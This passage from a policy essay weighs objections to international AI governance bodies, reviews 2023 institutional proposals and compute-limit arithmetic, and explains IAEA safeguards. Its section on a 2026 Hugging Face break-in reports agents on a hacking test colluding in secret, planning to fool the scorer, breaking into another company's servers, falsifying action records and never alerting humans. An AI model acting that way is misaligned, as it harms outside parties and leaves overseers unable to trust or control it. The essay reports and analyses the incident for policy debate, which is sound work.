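Gennarini offers little evidence about AI, however. Most of his examples concern abortion and gender policy, on which C-Fam campaigns. On AI he reports only that the United States opposed UN support for regulation and what he calls censorship, and that Argentina and Paraguay agreed. He also complains that UN ideas about gender entered American foreign-aid law. But Congress passed that law and can repeal it, so the decision remains with elected legislators, as the accountability argument requires, even if UN ideas persuaded them.

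Yoshua Bengio used sovereignty to argue the opposite when he briefed the Security Council in September 2025, warning governments not to cede it "to companies or the models they deploy", according to the United Nations transcript. A foreign AI system that breaks into a hospital's network overrides the host country's choices at least as much as a foreign inspector would, and the country has not invited it in. When one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government database, Australians had no vote over the officials who decide what OpenAI must do. If rule-makers should be accountable to the people their rules affect, rules made only in Washington fail that standard for everyone abroad whom an American model can harm.

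A state can also accept a treaty obligation without abandoning its sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, ruled so in a 1923 dispute over the Kiel Canal and described the right to enter such agreements as an attribute of sovereignty. Under the American constitution, two thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty. A treaty on AI would therefore have clearer democratic approval than either the directive of 12 June, which came from one department, or a framework that voters cannot read.

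A legislature's consent only partly answers the objection, because the legislature gives it once and the international body may later take on new tasks or tighten its limits by majority vote, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can. Citizens may then have to follow a decision their representatives opposed. The objection is serious against an inspectorate that writes its own rules, but much weaker against one that only checks compliance with rules its members wrote, especially if members can withdraw.

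### China's influence

Laura Caroli and Matt Mande make much of the case for this worry in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025). They argue that China's leaders see the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership and win sympathy, and that standards agreed by international consensus would dilute American influence. China has also invested heavily in standards bodies, though with mixed results. Governments insist on their right to shape the Panel, and Caroli and Mande ask how non-democratic states might use that right.

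They do not recommend staying away, though. They think the American refusal adds to a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. Even Gennarini, who is far more hostile to the UN, ends his testimony by calling for more American engagement there. He also sees Europe, rather than China, as the main rival. He says Europe supplies over 33 per cent of the UN's voluntary funding and China less than 1 per cent, and that European governments oppose American positions more effectively. His chart of these shares cites only Google's Gemini chatbot, so the figures need checking, but his general point is fair, because an American government that dislikes regulation has at least as much to fear from European influence as from Chinese.

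The Human Rights Council is a precedent for American absence from an international body. The United States voted against creating the Council in 2006 and withdrew in 2018 and again in 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), Esther Brimmer, who ran American policy on international organisations under President Obama, argues that this removed a serious diplomatic actor and left the new body to governments that wanted it to fail. The evidence is only suggestive, because the United States also sat on the Council for several years between its absences, and that membership did not satisfy its critics at home.

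An international body can be designed to limit a rival's influence without any country refusing to join. The UN's Panel already caps the number of members from any one country, so neither China nor the United States can dominate it by numbers. An inspectorate is a harder case because its staff might learn commercial or military secrets, and American officials have good reason to care who the inspectors are and what they can see. But an inspectorate that excluded China would leave the main rival uninspected. If American developers hurry because they fear Chinese progress, any agreement that lets them slow down has to include China.

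### Is existential risk an "ideological fixation"?

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to a scholarly defence of Kratsios's dismissal, though their claim is more modest. They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers did not intend, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and further research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always either going to hit or going to miss, and better measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of measurement will make it disappear.

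They expect the danger to be small for several reasons. Organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so one that misreads instructions or cuts corners should fail early. Deception by AI models is a real problem, but they consider it an engineering one, and developers can help catch it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They also reject safety researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because forecasters of AI takeover have neither comparable past cases, as a car insurer does, nor a precise model, as a poker player does. Finally, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

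The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the best available test of this optimism. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. By the test designers' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of those stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store to send more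 than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, so they did not simply submit them, though OpenAI had not switched on such a check. The agents organised large projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and some sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others. While looking for clues about how the scorer worked, they found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and on 11 July they became able to run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although their reasoning shows they recognised it was unethical and outside their assignment.

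The investigators found falsified records of what an agent had done in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests of the technique. According to Platformer, three to six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks weaker after this. They expected agents trained to maximise a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings, but these agents broke into another company. (OpenAI redacted details of how it trained the main model, so the comparison is loose.) They also expected early testing to filter out badly behaved systems, but here the harm happened during testing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that checks before release overlook AI companies' extensive internal use of their newest systems. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack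 ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The American framework of 2026 applies to models when they are released, so a model like this one could stay outside it indefinitely.

The incident's implications for the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control are far less clear. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they never found a general way to do it. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. METR and its partner did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR and its partner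 could not rule out that the model had misled them.

METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most were presumably much milder, but they make it hard to treat what happened in July as one company's bad luck.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went well beyond the joint report in a post of her own, which Platformer quotes. She judged that the agents had come "more than 50% of the way" to taking over completely. She worries that somewhat more capable and ambitious agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and recruit later models into it. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since agents obtained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, after the period the outside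 investigators studied. But the 50 per cent figure is one expert's impression of progress toward something that has never happened, not a measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numbers of this kind.

Other experts reject the takeover story altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of machines with intentions lets the company escape responsibility. An article from the University of Sydney calls the break-in a gross failure of security governance. A writer for Lawfare accepts that something real happened but thinks OpenAI used it to advertise the power of its models.

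These readings support the American position less than they first seem to. If the break-in was ordinary negligence, the obvious remedy would be to have outsiders check developers' engineering, which people could support without believing in machine takeover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) makes a related comparison with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. It warns against banning categories of experiment and favours building the capacity to respond. But it also recounts that after 1988, emergency response teams in different countries needed some 15 years to build working trust and common procedures. The foundation doubts that the world has that long this time.

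So it is wrong to call the question an "ideological fixation" when evidence can still change the answer. "Speculative" is defensible, but its implications differ between institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on risks, incident reporting, early warning systems and international cooperation, which they expect to help whether or not they are right about AI. An advisory panel fits that list. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom and controversial beliefs counts against compulsory limits on development, and supporters of such limits still have to answer it. An inspectorate that only investigated incidents after they happened would restrict very little and would supply the evidence both sides lack.

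### Large companies and poorer countries

In New Delhi, Kratsios said that safety rules protect established companies and isolate developing countries. Some investors made a similar complaint that summer, dismissing talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading firms to capture their regulators, or as a threat to open-source AI.

The economic argument is sound, because complying with a licence costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one and so burdens the small developer more. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to all policies of "nonproliferation", their term for limits on how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. Such policies leave fewer competitors. If many products then depend on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.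 And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees can study them closely enough to make them safer.

The American government itself provided an example in June 2026. The first users of GPT-5.6 were partners known to officials in Washington, and the directive against Anthropic shut out every foreign national, from rich and poor countries alike. No international body took part in either decision.

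Frontier AI development was also highly concentrated before any of these rules existed. When Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, briefed the UN Security Council in 2025, she blamed this on the prevailing method, which requires enormous amounts of data and computing power. For most countries, the main barrier is the cost of chips and electricity. Rules that start at a high compute threshold would not add to that barrier, since they would apply only to developers who can already afford training runs of that size.

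That answer may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of a given capability. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models, but lowering it would extend inspection to universities, small companies and developers in poorer countries. An inspectorate's designers will have to choose, and if they keep lowering the threshold, the American objection will gain force over time.

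The objection seems simply mistaken when applied to an advisory body. Governments that cannot afford to test frontier models gain the most from a panel that publishes what is known about those models. Developing countries also asked to help shape these institutions, so it is odd to protect them from a body they want to join.

### Tyranny, and who holds the power

Kratsios also claimed that officials preoccupied with risk "increase the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical control". Many people who want international governance also fear that AI will be used this way. When Bengio described three dangers to the Security Council, he put the concentration of economic, political and military power ahead of misuse and loss of control. He was thinking of companies and countries, whereas Kratsios was thinking of global bureaucrats.

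Narayanan and Kapoor see a dilemma. Defending against a runaway superintelligence would require humanity to unite and place AI under central control, but defending against people who use AI for terrorism, war or exploitation requires spreading power out so that it is harder to seize or abuse. Central control is also brittle, because if a model's weights leak or the approved safety method fails, a society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands may have little else to protect it. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer several regulators, perhaps even competing ones.

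The strength of this objection depends on what the international body would control. A panel of scientists would control nothing a tyrant could use. An inspectorate that counts chips and reads training records would hold sensitive information, and a corrupt one could leak it or accuse the wrong party, but it would not operate any powerful AI itself. The danger would be serious if the body could decide who may build frontier models, and greatest if it ran the only laboratory allowed to build them, because anyone who took over the body would then control the technology.

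National governments can abuse the same power, and the United States has already used some of it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly approving one political party as a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, while refusing the other. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical and come from a partisan opponent, and the think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was acting for safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Outsiders can't rule out the second motive when neither the standard nor the reasons are public.

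American officials would have trouble defending the directive of 12 June if they objected to central control itself. The Commerce Department alone, using export law and without specifying its concern, made a commercial product unavailable worldwide. For a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Seoul, the department was acting as a global authority over AI in which their countries had no seat. The administration has therefore accepted strong central control over frontier models when Washington holds it, and its objection to international bodies is mostly about who holds the power.

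The distinction can still be defended on principle. An American president faces courts, elections and a press, and a customer who loses access to an American model can turn to a Chinese or European one. A single world authority would leave its subjects no alternative. That is a good argument against giving any one body the power to license AI worldwide, but it gives less support to the current American framework, which Congress did not write and the public cannot read. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to overrule the president. An international body that could restrict developers would need equivalents of all three. States could fairly easily write disclosure rules and a tribunal into a treaty, but no existing institution could plausibly fill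 the role of Congress.

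## What did the 2023 proposals ask of developers and governments?

The best-known proposal for an international body that could restrict AI developers came from OpenAI, itself a developer. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement published on 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed coordination among the leading developers, an international authority over the most powerful systems, and research into making superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. The coordination among developers would depend on public power, so the first two proposals were not separate alternatives for companies and governments.

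### What OpenAI's leaders proposed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts" to maintain safety and to help society absorb the new systems smoothly. The second purpose could justify a slower pace even for AI that works exactly as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from earlier in 2023, similarly says that slowing down may be important to give society time to adapt, even if the technical safety problems don't require it.

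The statement describes two ways to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree" that frontier capability would grow no faster than a certain rate each year. The statement does not specify who "we" are, but it says the agreement would have "the backing power of a new organization" like the authority it describes later.

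Governments would run the joint project and the authority would back the growth limit, so neither arrangement leaves companies to police one another. The proposal doesn't explain why the limit needs backing, but the likely reason is that a developer that keeps to it risks losing customers and investors to one that ignores it. Each developer will therefore want proof that the others are complying, and some penalty if they are not. The earlier OpenAI statement suggested only that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, with independent review before training began. It mentioned no organisation to hold them to the agreement.

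The authority would be "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set how securely they had to keep it. Because it could restrict deployment, it would be the kind of centralised control that Washington rejects. Altman and his colleagues thought the world would "eventually" need such a body, and that tracking compute and energy use might make it workable. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

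The statement proposed that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then put those parts into law. A government can accept both steps and still refuse the agency, but the statement presents them as preparation for it.

The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI should be allowed to say. Companies and open-source projects could build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The proposal described the risks of 2023 systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, and warned that applying the same standards to them would distract from far more powerful systems. These limits partly address the American complaints about overregulation and about rules that crush small firms. They do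 not address the objection to focusing on existential risk, since the agency would exist mainly to deal with the danger that Kratsios calls an ideological fixation.

The statement doesn't give a number for the threshold, set voting rules, or say what happens if a state refuses to let inspectors in. It calls for strong public oversight, with people around the world deciding democratically on the limits for AI systems, but acknowledges that its authors did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. It therefore leaves open the question of accountability that troubles American critics of the UN.

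They also explained why they did not propose halting development. They expected benefits from superintelligence, and they thought a halt would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then, because superintelligence was becoming cheaper to build and more groups were trying to build it. The same trends would make a growth limit harder to enforce. A limit whose threshold rises with the frontier is still easier to enforce than a halt in one respect, because the authority has to watch only the few developers near the top.

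Two of the three authors returned to the idea in July 2026. Altman said the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sutskever, by then at another company, signed the industry letter calling for the tools to pace development, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

### How much time a growth limit would buy

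Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows, without stopping it. The simplest version limits compute. But developers also get more out of each unit of compute through better training methods and data. Researchers multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in "effective compute", which is roughly the compute that older methods would have needed for the same result.

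*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a round figure used for illustration, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. If an agreement allowed compute only to double each year, effective compute would still grow 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year.

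The time needed for a 100-fold gain is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. This is 4.61 ÷ 2.71, or 1.7 years, without the limit and 4.61 ÷ 1.79, or 2.6 years, with it. The limit would therefore delay the gain by only about ten months. Holding effective compute to 3-fold yearly growth would require developers to stop increasing their compute, and holding it to 2-fold growth would require them to cut their compute by a third every year.

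The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, which is poorly known. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from 231 language models that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for 10-fold or more, and notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. The highest figure, about 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the lowest-compute model at a given level improves on earlier ones, so it probably reflects followers' progress more than the leader's.

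| Efficiency gain per year | 100-fold gain if compute grows 5-fold a year | 100-fold gain if compute grows 2-fold a year | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 18 months |
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 4 months |
| 60-fold | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 2 months |

All of these rows assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. That probably understates the delay from the limit, because researchers need compute to test new methods. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion to compute, the 100-fold gain in the main example would take about 3.9 years, so the limit would delay it by more than two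 years instead of ten months. The delay would be this long only if the limit covered the compute that developers use for experiments. If it applied only to the largest training runs, developers could use the spare chips to find better methods.

Efficiency also improves unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one design change, the move to the "transformer" architecture used in today's language models. At very small scales, the gain over a decade could be only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. So a compute limit might work better than the averages suggest for several years, and then one invention could make it ineffective. Past averages are also a poor guide if AI systems take over more of the research.

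Negotiators would have to decide how the limit applies to each developer. If every company may double its own compute each year, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps that tenfold lead while the agreement lasts. OpenAI's wording, growth "at the frontier", suggests a common ceiling instead, which would let rivals catch up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, recounts the argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to a limit on each company's growth for the same reason. A common ceiling would look fairer to China, but American companies would lose the lead that the AI Action Plan is meant to protect.

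### Why capability is harder to limit than compute

OpenAI's leaders proposed to limit capability itself. In principle this is the better target, because the concern is dangerous abilities, and a limit on them would also cover gains from efficiency. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without that method improve by only 6 points a year. A limit on training compute alone could have missed much of this acceleration.

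A capability limit needs a scale, however. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how to build the kind that Epoch AI uses. They took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and fitted one equation to them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many benchmarks have been run on more than one model, the equation can be used to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

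This works well for studying trends, and the single number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but it would have serious problems as a legal limit. The data fit equally well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches, so the researchers had to set the zero and the unit by choosing one benchmark as a reference. Governments would have to agree on that choice and on every later revision, and revisions would be frequent because models outgrow most benchmarks within years or even months. The newest tests matter most at the frontier but are the hardest to place on the scale, because few models have done well on them yet.

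A single number also doesn't show what a model is especially good at. Anthropic's models did better than the equation predicted on a software engineering test and worse on one that involves images, while Google's showed roughly the reverse. A company could stay under a general limit while its model became much better at hacking or biology. Separate limits for each dangerous skill would solve this, but each limit would need its own tests.

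Measuring models precisely enough to apply a fair annual limit would also be difficult. Anson Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated them. A fair limit would have to distinguish between these models, but their results also depend on the software that testers put around them, which often differs between published scores.

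The worst problem with a capability limit may be that nobody can score a model until it exists, and by then it may already be dangerous or easy to steal. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they will run. A capability limit would also give companies, which now want high scores, a reason to want low ones, and they could get them by tuning a model to do badly on the official tests. So an enforceable version would probably limit compute and use capability tests as a check, which is closer to OpenAI's earlier statement than to its proposal of May 2023.

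### Certifying countries instead of companies

Other 2023 proposals focused less on pace and more on who would enforce the rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of dealing directly with most companies. It would check whether a country had adopted common minimum standards and could enforce them.

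Under the researchers' proposal, the national regulator would handle day-to-day oversight and issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model that took more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, and would have to submit details of the data, method and hardware before training began. Companies that train such models would also need a second licence, which they would get by showing that their systems were secure and that they had followed earlier rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. They could not serve unlicensed developers, and would have to account for their chips and report when customers trained frontier models.

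Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade, by refusing imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The researchers borrowed this approach from aviation and strengthened it by letting a country keep its own certificate only if its laws contained these trade restrictions. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort that each government would rather leave to others. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default unless governments acted together to prevent it. The drawback is that if one large market left, others might follow.

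This design is the easiest of the group to reconcile with American ideas of sovereignty. National officials would write the detailed rules and inspect national companies, and Trager and colleagues point out that countries could do this without granting the organisation any special authority by treaty. But a country that depends on trade would have little real freedom to refuse, and the United States might be judged by a body it does not control. The trade rules would also be hard to apply. The researchers concede that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods, and as AI enters office work, almost any product could have some uncertified AI in its supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids part of this problem with a narrower penalty, under which countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

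The plan excludes military AI. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought that arms control would take longer. Under this exclusion, a government could escape the standards by moving a project under its defence ministry, unless other governments agreed on how to classify it.

### One laboratory for the world

The most restrictive of these designs appeared in October 2023. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argued that audits of a finished model come too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They wanted states to set up a single secure laboratory by treaty and to bar everyone else in the world from building advanced AI.

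The ban would apply to training runs above a set amount of compute, and the researchers suggested 10²⁴ operations. Trager's group would require only a licence at that threshold, which is a sixth of the compute in the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights. Governments that joined would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. Since cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they host, Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring at first. Later, states would have to keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out.

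The laboratory's scientists would work on systems cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks and could face prison for breaking secrecy rules. They would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then move on to stronger ones. Members would share the results, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, proposes a global cap on compute to give the laboratory time to do this without a race.

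OpenAI's joint government project would absorb "many" existing efforts, whereas the project proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid efforts outside it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that safer systems might be weaker, that a single centre might produce fewer ideas than many competing groups, and that openness to all member countries would conflict with secrecy. They did not address the hardest part of the plan, which is whether governments would accept the ban.

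The compute figure proposed in 2023 is already outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the 2023 figure, to February 2025. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to keep raising the threshold to keep the number of cases manageable, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to lower it over time as training became more efficient.

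### Four institutions, or seven

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separated the tasks that other designs combine. It described four institutions: a commission to build scientific agreement, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research.

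They were confident only about the commission, which they considered worthwhile in most circumstances, though they worried that politics would interfere with its science. It is also the only one of the four with a close counterpart at the UN today, the scientific Panel, which Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, co-chairs. They thought the governance organisation might be valuable if the dangers were global and technical defences in one country were not enough. It could rely on self-reporting, review countries' regulations, or inspect large data centres, and they expected agreement to be harder to reach with more intrusive checks. A small group of countries could start sooner but might find it harder to bring in others later.

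The other two institutions each pose a safety risk. A partnership that spreads advanced AI gives poorer countries a reason to join and accept restrictions, but those general-purpose systems could also help attackers. A joint safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need attention.

| Design | Who joins | What it limits | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority | Companies voluntarily at first, then individual countries, eventually every effort above a threshold | Yearly growth of frontier capability; deployment and security of the most powerful systems | A new international authority |
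| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | States, possibly with companies and civil society; perhaps a small group first | Unsafe development and use of advanced models, through common standards | National regulators, perhaps with international monitoring and import restrictions |
| Trager and colleagues' certification body | States, perhaps a small group first | Unlicensed civilian models, companies and data centres above set sizes | National regulators, with trade restrictions by other certified states |
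| Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium | States that sign a treaty, ideally including the United States and China | All large training runs outside one laboratory | Member governments, through cloud companies and chip controls |

These designs have much in common, but they were not developed independently. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both the four-institution paper and the certification plan. Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote the four-institution paper, and Altman and his colleagues thanked him in their statement. Employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also worked on the proposals. The shared preference for compute thresholds and a focus on frontier models may reflect the views of a small circle of experts as much as separate lines of evidence.

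In the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 49 proposals from the wider literature into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. The authority OpenAI proposed fits the enforcement model, and Trager's certification proposal fits the regulatory coordination model. The consortium fits the joint research model but adds a monopoly.

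An especially large number of proposals dealt with enforcement, but relatively few covered emergency response. These included a body to help national regulators keep the peace amid rapid change and a system of international alerts like Interpol's "red notices". The reviewers also pointed to the 1986 convention under which states notify one another of nuclear accidents, a model that nobody had yet applied to AI. The neglect of emergency response looks like a mistake after the break-ins of 2026. The narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September 2026 is closer to an emergency arrangement than to any of the more ambitious proposals.

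Maas and Villalobos also warned in 2023 that people who propose new institutions often underestimate how much world politics has changed since states created the old ones. American policy was already moving away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. This shift began before the Trump administration rejected international AI governance bodies, so a different president might soften American opposition without reviving the treaty-based designs.

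Some critics of an IAEA for AI thought that states would find such intense oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate, even if the inspections were technically possible. Another doubted that inspectors could safeguard AI as they do nuclear material, and recommended copying the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well a country's own regulators are prepared. That would be close to Trager's certification. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists further differences: AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect, and comes largely from private companies. She still finds the comparison useful, partly because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can show which conditions made it work for nuclear technology.

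## What do nuclear safeguards and other international regimes show?

The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor or punish a state, so an AI agency modeled on it would be less powerful than the phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests. The IAEA also checks the countries that first built nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, far less thoroughly than it checks Japan or Brazil. This makes it an awkward template for an agency that would mainly oversee American and Chinese AI developers.

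### How the IAEA checks a state

Nuclear safeguards start with what a government declares. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state tells the agency what material it has and where, and describes the layout of each new plant before any material arrives so that inspectors can plan where to measure.

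Inspectors then compare the books with the material, using a simple sum:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with a measured 109 kg. One kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be off, or someone may have taken it. To judge how much such a gap matters, the IAEA (2022) uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures include an allowance for waste in manufacturing, so they are larger than the amount in the bomb itself. They are also partly a convention. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving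 Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed its numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

Accounting alone can miss a theft. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 8 kg. A state could also replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore put seals on containers, install cameras and take samples for analysis.

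Inspectors also have to check often enough. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. Materials that can be converted faster need more frequent checks. Even so, the agency offers only "credible" assurance and hopes that the risk of early discovery will deter most would-be cheats.

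By 2024 the IAEA was applying safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises take part through "voluntary offers". Each government lists the facilities it is willing to open, the IAEA picks some of them, and the government can later withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

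The full system of IAEA safeguards applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons. An inspectorate for frontier AI would ask the United States and China to accept full inspection, which the IAEA has never asked of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a closer precedent, because it inspects commercial chemical plants in the United States under a treaty that the Senate approved in 1997. But Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

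### Failures in Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, passed these inspections while it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly on a site that the inspectors visited regularly. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider access. The checks on declared material had worked as intended, but Iraq had not declared its most important equipment and material.

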